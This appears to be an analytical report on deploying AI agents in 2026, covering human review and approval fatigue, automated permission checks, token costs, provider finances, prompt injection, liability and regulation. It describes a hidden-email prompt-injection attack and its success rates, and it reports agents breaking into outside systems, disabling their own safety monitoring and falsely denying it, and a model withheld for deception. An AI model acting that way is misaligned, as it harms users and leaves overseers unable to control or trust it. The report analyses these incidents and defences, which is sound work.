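GLM-5.2 was the only one of the 16 systems to fail, although it was as accurate on its own as GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. Its policy left 89% of verdicts unchecked, and its estimated reliability was only just above the target. Better reviewers couldn't have prevented the failure, because they would have seen so few of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only because a person reviewed everything. It used only five confidence values, so any threshold would have accepted either too many verdicts or none.

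Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its unchecked verdicts were more often right. The reliability formula implies that about 84% of them were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

At a target of 85%, the savings nearly disappear, because every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they saw, so no policy could exceed 90% reliability. The result depends heavily on this assumption. With GPT-5.4, for instance, the policy fails if reviewers are right less than about 80% of the time.

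### When people approve without reading

Many agents ask a person to approve actions, such as running a command or sending a message, before taking them. These requests can use up the time the agent was supposed to save. If a task would take a person an hour, and the agent makes 40 requests that each take a minute to read, judge and recover from, the person saves at most 20 minutes and can't concentrate on anything else in the meantime. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), reviews can also get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed.

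An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people become much less likely to catch dangerous requests as a session goes on. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

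Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they check carefully, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that people pay attention when a request is rare and offers them a real choice.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also had no stake in the code, and developers are probably more careful with their own files. But this doesn't explain why the testers got worse as they handled more requests, since they had no stake at the start of a session either.

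The 13.6% is also far below the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for their reviewers, but the jobs are very different. A clinician in the audit would study a finished case that the agent had marked as doubtful, while the testers faced a stream of mostly harmless commands. Still, a firm that relies on reviewers should measure how often they are right under a normal workload.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, users were asked to approve an action without being told what it would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These counts don't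 show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble.

Products often offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle these requests. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only mean that the user is tired of being asked. That possibility also casts some doubt on Anthropic's view that experienced users approve more automatically because they have come to trust the agent.

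### Permissions in dots

An always-on agent makes the problem worse because its owner may not be there to answer. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that, at launch, dots asked for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes several levels of approval for connected apps. A user can allow one action, future low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, all supported actions from then on. Members of company-managed workspaces don't get the last option.

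Permission problems were frequent in Shipper's early test. His dot also often failed to connect to the browser inside the app, and both he and the dot got confused about whether it should work there, on its own computer or in a separate chat. These were faults in new software, not signs of fatigue, but they show how much an always-on agent depends on its permission system. If a request fails or goes unanswered, the agent can't finish the work its owner left it.

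Shipper used his dot largely to sort messages and warn him of calendar clashes. Both jobs need little permission because the agent mostly reads, the same read-only arrangement that builders chose for their business agents in 2025. OpenAI still requires approval when money is involved. When it extended dots to the Plus plan in December, it also gave American subscribers Wallet, a feature that Ortiz reported completes purchases with the user's approval.

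### Ways to ask less often

Developers have few good alternatives to constant permission requests. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand was often an AI reviewer over which users had little or no control.

A sandbox can remove many permission requests, because the agent doesn't need approval for actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. This only works if the sandbox is set up correctly, and it can't help with tasks that must affect the outside world, such as sending an invoice.

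Letting users write their own rules in advance did badly in a test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, the users' rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either case-by-case approval or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that got through.

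Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would barely have helped. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

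Weaker evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions.

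### Will the limits last?

One view is that tight limits on agents are temporary. Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among all users, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had.

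*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also predicts that people will be unable to approve every action as tasks get longer. It recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, much as firms do in staged rollouts.

Anthropic's case for an overhang is weaker than it looks. It relies partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, and few firms would leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time.

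Pan and colleagues, by contrast, think that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has to happen while the agent is working, because checking the final output misses some errors and no test can cover every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. This is a good argument that testing alone isn't enough, but it is a less convincing argument for human supervisors, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

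A better reason to expect people to stay involved is that they do more than catch errors. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that an agent may need a person to authorize an action or to clarify what they want. Greater accuracy doesn't remove either need. An agent may calculate a refund correctly, but someone still has to decide whether to make an exception for a loyal customer.

Current practice already separates the two purposes of human checking. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent's work affects other teams. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. As agents improve, firms will therefore probably loosen limits on the number of steps an agent can take, but require approval for payments, commitments and irreversible changes for much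 longer.

How fast firms loosen the step limits will depend on the kind of work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how software engineers increasingly judge an agent by evidence it can produce, such as passing automated tests, so they don't have to follow each step. Most other jobs have no such tests. The insurance agent's builders, for instance, learn of some mistakes only when those mistakes cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval.

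## Cost: what a finished task costs

A firm that uses an agent pays for computing, for people to check the results, and for failures. Computing gets most of the attention because only it has a published price, but for many jobs it is probably the smallest of the three costs. For the companies that sell agents, computing is the main expense, and in 2026 it affected which customers could use an agent and when.

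### Why agents use so much computing

AI companies charge for the use of their models by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. An assistant that answers a question might read and write a total of 2,000 tokens. An agent runs its model dozens of times, and because the model retains nothing between runs, the software around it has to resend the whole record at every step.

Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, such as part of a web page and the agent's next command. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first step, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the fiftieth. With *n* steps that each add *k* tokens,

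tokens read = *k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Over 50 steps, the agent reads a total of 2.55 million tokens, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. Over 100 steps, it reads 10.1 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. A chat assistant also rereads its conversation, but five exchanges of 2,000 tokens add up to only 30,000 tokens of reading.

Providers reduce this cost by caching. They save the results of processing the earlier part of the record, so the model only has to process what is new, and they charge less for the saved part. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step run has 100,000 tokens at full price and 2.45 million at a tenth. It costs as much as 345,000 ordinary tokens, about 86% less than without caching. The discounted rereading still costs more than twice as much as the new text.

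Caching works only while the beginning of the record stays the same. If the software changes a line near the top, such as the current time, the model has to reprocess everything from that line on. Providers also delete the saved results after a while, a disadvantage for an always-on agent that may wait hours between steps.

The software can also replace old parts of the record with a summary. If it did so after every ten steps, and each summary took 2,000 tokens, the agent would read about 630,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million, not counting the tokens used to produce the summaries. But a summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as the requirement that a flight land before the conference opens.

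Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and providers typically charge several times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads. If the reasoning stays in the record, the model also rereads it at every later step. A model that needs less reasoning to find the right action therefore costs less to run, even at the same price per token.

### The cost of a usable result

A cheap run can still be a bad purchase if the results need a lot of checking or often turn out to be wrong. The expected cost of giving a task to an agent is

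run + review + (chance of failure × cost of doing the task by hand) + (chance of an unnoticed error × its damage)

Suppose an agent costs $4 to run and $10 to review, and succeeds 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the reviewer rejects the result and a person does the task instead. Assume the reviewer misses no errors. A task that would cost $90 by hand then costs $4 + $10 + 0.2 × $90 = $32 with the agent, a saving of $58. A task that would cost $15 by hand costs $4 + $10 + 0.2 × $15 = $17 with the agent, a loss of $2 despite the 80% success rate.

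A hundred attempts cost $1,400 and produce 80 usable results, so the cost per accepted result is $17.50. The agent saves money only on tasks that cost more than that to do by hand.

Cheaper computing would make little difference to the small task. If the run were free, the task would cost $13, only $2 less than doing it by hand. Dropping the review would save more, but nobody would catch the 20% of results that are wrong, so the firm would save money overall only if the average mistake did less than $55 of damage.

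Even rare unnoticed errors can add more to the cost of a task than the run itself. On the $90 task, a 2% chance of missing a mistake that costs $1,000 adds $20 on average, which raises the total to $52. At 5.8%, the saving disappears.

Larger tasks spread the cost of review over more work, but agents fail at them more often. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines Ord's model of a constant failure rate with the price of computing. In that combined model, the cost of one success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labour grows only in proportion to it. Beyond some length the agent is no longer worth using, and Stakenborg argues that price cuts alone can't raise that limit much.

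In a simple version of this argument, each attempt costs a fixed share *s* of what a person would cost. If the agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, it needs on average 2^(*t* ÷ *h*) attempts at a task of length *t* for one success. It breaks even at

*t* = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *s*)

If an attempt costs 3% of the human price, the limit is about five times the horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit, while halving the cost of an attempt adds only one horizon to it. A tenfold cost cut would still raise the limit to about 8.4 horizons.

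Including the cost of review strengthens the case for Stakenborg's conclusion. If checking an attempt costs 20% as much as doing the task by hand, the limit falls to about 2.1 horizons, and free computing would raise it only to 2.3. The formula assumes that an agent that fails a task may succeed on the next attempt. Agents often fail the same task every time, so the real limit is probably lower.

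### What a run costs at 2026 prices

*GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost twice as much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* puts Terra's price per token at a quarter of Claude Opus 5.5's and a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's.

The table shows what the 50-step run costs at these prices if the model writes 500 tokens at each step and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

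| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Reading without caching | Reading with caching | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $2.55 | $0.35 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $5.10 | $0.69 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10.20 | $1.38 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $25.50 | $3.45 | $1.25 |

An agent's actual bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Aleinikov cites independent tests in which Terra used twice as many tokens as Sol, yet calculates that Terra costs 44% less per task. Using twice as many tokens of every kind would have cancelled out Terra's lower price, so the extra tokens were probably output tokens, which can be a small part of an agent's bill.

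The difference can also favour the cheaper model. OpenAI compared Terra with Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, OpenAI found that Terra used less than a third as many tokens and cost about one-ninth as much per task.

### Is the same ability getting cheaper?

OpenAI's results suggest that the same level of ability is quickly getting cheaper. On Agents' Last Exam, Terra at its medium setting scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, at about a third of the cost. It also matched GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost ten times as much.

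Everyday tasks show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *LifeVal* tests how well AI completes chores such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. A post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), gives scores on the benchmark's 169 tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 80.0% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. Astra, the newest of the three, cost about twice as much to run as GPT-5.6 but scored only 0.6 points higher.

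These are a seller's measurements of its own products. The forum post points out that OpenAI hasn't released the full list of tasks or the scoring method, so outsiders can't reproduce the LifeVal scores. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that prices are falling. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

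The cost of the most capable agents may not fall, because developers can spend their savings on longer runs. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) raised this possibility. Ord used a METR chart of how each agent's time horizon grows with its budget for a task. He divided the budget by the horizon to get the cost per hour of human work, and compared it with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

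At their most economical, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and would fail half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

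Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. A larger problem is that his method divides the budget in METR's chart by the horizon, which makes an hour of work look too expensive. The budget is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most runs cost far less. It also has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, because successes on those tasks help raise the horizon.

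Pricing the tokens that agents actually used gives much lower figures. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29. By early 2026, the best models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that share hadn't risen as horizons grew. Successful runs may be cheaper than typical ones, and these figures exclude the cost of review. But even if they were ten times too low, computing would cost less than a third of an engineer's pay for the same work, so its price probably isn't what stops firms from giving such work to agents.

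Consumer products are different because the user isn't replacing an engineer's wages. At the prices in the table, with caching, a $20 monthly subscription would cover about four 50-step runs on GPT-6 Astra, or about 43 on Terra. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its developer prices, but an always-on agent could easily do more than one run a day.

### Who pays for heavy use

A flat subscription puts the risk of heavy use on the seller. One example is Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX introduced in August 2026. It had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by November (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*), but Elon Musk called its running costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested that the company was giving users less computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

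According to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026), Musk was replying to a subscriber who had used up his allowance four days early and wanted it reset. With a flat price, the seller can lose more money as people use the agent more. The seller then has to raise the price, find a cheaper way to run the agent or limit its use. Limits are particularly awkward for an agent meant to be always on.

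OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, Codex, ChatGPT for Excel and Workspace Agents all draw on a shared usage allowance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. A task uses more of the allowance if it is larger or more complex, or if the user picks a more expensive model. When the allowance runs out, some Codex subscribers can buy extra credits, while others have to upgrade or wait for it to reset.

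A pool protects the seller from the heaviest users, but customers can't easily tell how many tasks their allowance will cover. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent can use very different amounts of computing on repeated runs of one task. OpenAI lets an organisation's administrators set spending limits for the whole workspace, a group or one person. A limit keeps the bill under control, but an agent that reaches it halfway through a job may leave nothing usable.

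Developers who build on a model usually pay for each token. This is how Anthropic earns most of its revenue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers therefore pay for failed runs too, and have to make sure the successful ones are worth the total cost.

Meta's Muse, by contrast, is free to use. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, intends to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. As an invented example, if a shopping task used 50 cents of computing and Meta took 3% of the price, the purchase would have to be about $17 to cover the cost. If only one task in five ended in a purchase, the average purchase would have to be about $83. Jobs such as sorting email would earn nothing, so commissions from shopping would have to cover their costs too.

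### How computing costs delayed dots

OpenAI released dots to its higher-paying customers first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that Pro and Business Premium subscribers each got one dot on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI planned to sell extra dots later. Conversations with a dot didn't count towards ChatGPT's usage limits, so OpenAI bore the cost of long conversations.

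On the same day, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan with its highest allowance and reduced the usage included in its $200 plan. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took the new tiers as a sign that the company was short of computing power. This is plausible because Altman had given the same reason for limiting dots to Pro subscribers.

At first, every dot used GPT-6 Astra for all its tasks, and each needed its own cloud computer. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that dots were "on the compute heavy side". According to Forlini, a wider public release would require a breakthrough in efficiency, which Fry expected.

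OpenAI then reduced the cost in two ways. On 3 November it announced a system that sends each of a dot's tasks to a suitable model, so that some could run on Terra instead of Astra. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI says costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder LifeVal tasks. On 2 December it gave dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and Ortiz reports that they paid nothing extra.

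These figures fit OpenAI's explanation. The cheapest Pro plan cost $100 a month, five times the price of Plus. A sevenfold fall in the cost of each task would more than make up for the lower price if Plus subscribers gave their dots as much work as Pro subscribers did. Fry had also named efficiency as the condition for a wider release a month before OpenAI announced that it had met that condition, so the company didn't invent the explanation afterwards.

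Cost was one reason for the delay, but OpenAI says it was also making dots more reliable. Even Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland had to wait until December, which Ortiz attributes to regulatory approvals.

The wider release also doesn't prove that $20 a month covers the cost of running a dot. OpenAI was competing with a free product from Meta and may have accepted a loss to keep its customers. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. OpenAI could still limit dots later, as SpaceX did with Grok Bot, if people use them more than it expects.

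### Anthropic's computing bill

A provider's costs depend not only on how efficiently it uses computing but also on the price it pays, which varies with when and how it buys. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, published its third-quarter results. Revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

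Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing it had bought on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as a scheduling problem. Customers may be ready to use a model before the provider's cheaper capacity is available, so the provider has to buy expensive capacity or turn work away.

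Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Those shares imply costs of about $5.5 billion and $9.8 billion, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to computing and infrastructure. These totals don't show what an agent run costs, because they probably include training new models and Anthropic sells chat as well as agents.

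The operating loss also makes the quarter look worse than it was, because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the charge and share-based pay, fell only from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic's spending on computing fell sharply relative to its revenue over a full year. MarketWatch reports that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 382% from the third quarter of 2025, while revenue rose 1,127%. In that earlier quarter, therefore, Anthropic spent roughly one and a half times its revenue on computing.

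Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper capacity. It owes $69.8 billion of that by the end of September 2027, about 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that revenue may not keep growing, which would leave it with more computing than its customers were paying for.

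## Security, liability and permission to act

An agent's worst mistakes can do far more harm than making someone redo the task. If an assistant misreads an email, its user gets a bad summary and can check it before acting. An agent with access to the same inbox can forward the email, delete it, or pay the attached invoice.

Agents need this access to be useful. Ortiz reports that since 2 December 2026 dots have been able to sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that owners can forward messages to them. Strangers write many of those messages and most of the web pages an agent reads. If an agent trusts one it shouldn't, a bank can sometimes reverse a resulting payment, but nobody can take back private data once a stranger has it.

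### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because an AI model receives both instructions and data as text, while an ordinary program keeps them separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

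In 2025 developers didn't expect to eliminate prompt injection. Anthropic had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* still described as a meaningful risk. In December OpenAI said the problem might never be fully solved. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, compared with a success rate of 3.7% without them.

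Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, show how much such figures depend on the attacker. The safeguards in the last column scan incoming text for planted instructions. The browser test also used auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on each action.

| Setting | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Written against an older model; 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
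| Controlling a computer screen | Attacker trained on the 14 test cases; 200 attempts at each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | Stronger attacker trained on the 40 test scenarios; 200 attempts at each | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The lack of successful attacks in the browser test is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1. Even if the attacks were typical of real ones and the 1,100 attempts were independent, a true success rate of nearly 0.3% could still have produced no successes.

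The coding result, by contrast, overstates the risk. The security company Gray Swan trained its attacker on the test's own scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually can't rehearse on the target and risks discovery with each attempt. It is still worrying that one safeguard weakened another. A separate Anthropic filter passes some requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

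The same model can also score worse when a benchmark adds new attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks that have worked on several models, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was initially 2.0% after 15 attempts. It was 4.8% in the September results, which included 670 new attacks.

Defences have nonetheless improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reported on tests from February 2026 in which an attacker trying to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer screen succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a September test of Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 14 cases, with 200 attempts at each. The change is large, though the two tests may differ in difficulty.

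Products also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when the attack comes through the chat and 3.77% when it comes through tools or outside content, which is the route that matters for agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots used at launch, as "significantly more robust" than Sol, but gives no rate.

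Even a low attack success rate can let many attacks through at scale. About 0.1% of first attempts on the benchmark succeed against Fable 5.1, so a million hostile emails might succeed a thousand times. In practice, most attacks would probably fail against every agent, and a few would work on many agents at once because those agents run the same model.

OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's customers for signs of unauthorized behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Fast Company Middle East reports that these checks can also pause legitimate work.

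### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI's most embarrassing incidents of 2026 happened without an outside attacker. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

*GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) also lists unauthorized access to American and Australian government systems. The Australian case was a breach of a Medicare data portal in June, which the government didn't learn of until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

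By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

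Buyers can't use the number of cases to estimate how often an agent will misbehave, because that number depends on how many tasks OpenAI's agents ran and how hard the company looked. The Hugging Face agents were also test systems, not products on sale. The delay in the Medicare case is more directly relevant to buyers. European law, for example, generally gives a firm 72 hours to report a personal data breach after learning of it. A firm whose agent causes a breach may learn of it only if the agent reports it honestly or the developer notices and tells the firm.

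California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If courts accept that argument, a developer's legal exposure will extend well beyond its customers.

### Who pays for a mistake

When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as buying the wrong ticket, the person or firm using it will usually bear the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A customer therefore probably can't cancel a purchase just because the agent made it alone.

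In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot was an assistant rather than an agent. But the reasoning seems to apply more strongly to an agent that the airline had authorized to grant refunds itself.

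The user can try to recover the loss from the developer, but the developer's terms of service may limit recovery to a small amount. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if an agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account. Large firms can negotiate better terms, but households probably can't.

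Insurance could fill this gap, but ordinary business policies may not cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. By contrast, the Canadian specialist Armilla began offering cover for AI errors in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

Prompt injection is particularly hard to insure because many customers can suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million every year and can set its premiums accordingly. If one attack hits all the firms, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year of the attack. The average annual payout is the same, but a $1 billion loss would bankrupt a small insurer.

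Congress may shift some of the cost to developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but not a customer whose own agent overpaid for a flight. It could raise prices and delay releases, but it could also make firms more willing to let agents deal with outsiders. The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

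### Permission from websites and regulators

A site's owner may object to an agent even when the agent has its user's permission. The main American test is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026 Amazon won a court order barring the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August.

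The decision depended on who accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that federal computer-crime law applies to whoever intentionally enters a computer without authorization. Comet runs on the shopper's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's site and that the agent is only a tool. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

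The judges also wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon, which called the agent "uniquely reckless", asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

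The ruling is a substantial win for browser agents, but it does not give them a general right to access websites. The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. If the shopper is the one using the site, Amazon may be able to enforce those rules against the shopper, for example by suspending an account. The ruling may also be less helpful to agents such as dots, which work from computers in the cloud. With those agents, the developer's machines contact the shop, a fact missing from Perplexity's case.

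Regulators can also delay a product in a whole region, as they did with dots in Europe. Ortiz doesn't identify the approvals behind the nine-week wait, so it's unclear whether rules specific to agents caused the delay. The wait was also short compared with the years that wide use is likely to take.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best test of whether these risks slow deployment came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's safety verdict and reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. The next day OpenAI launched dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

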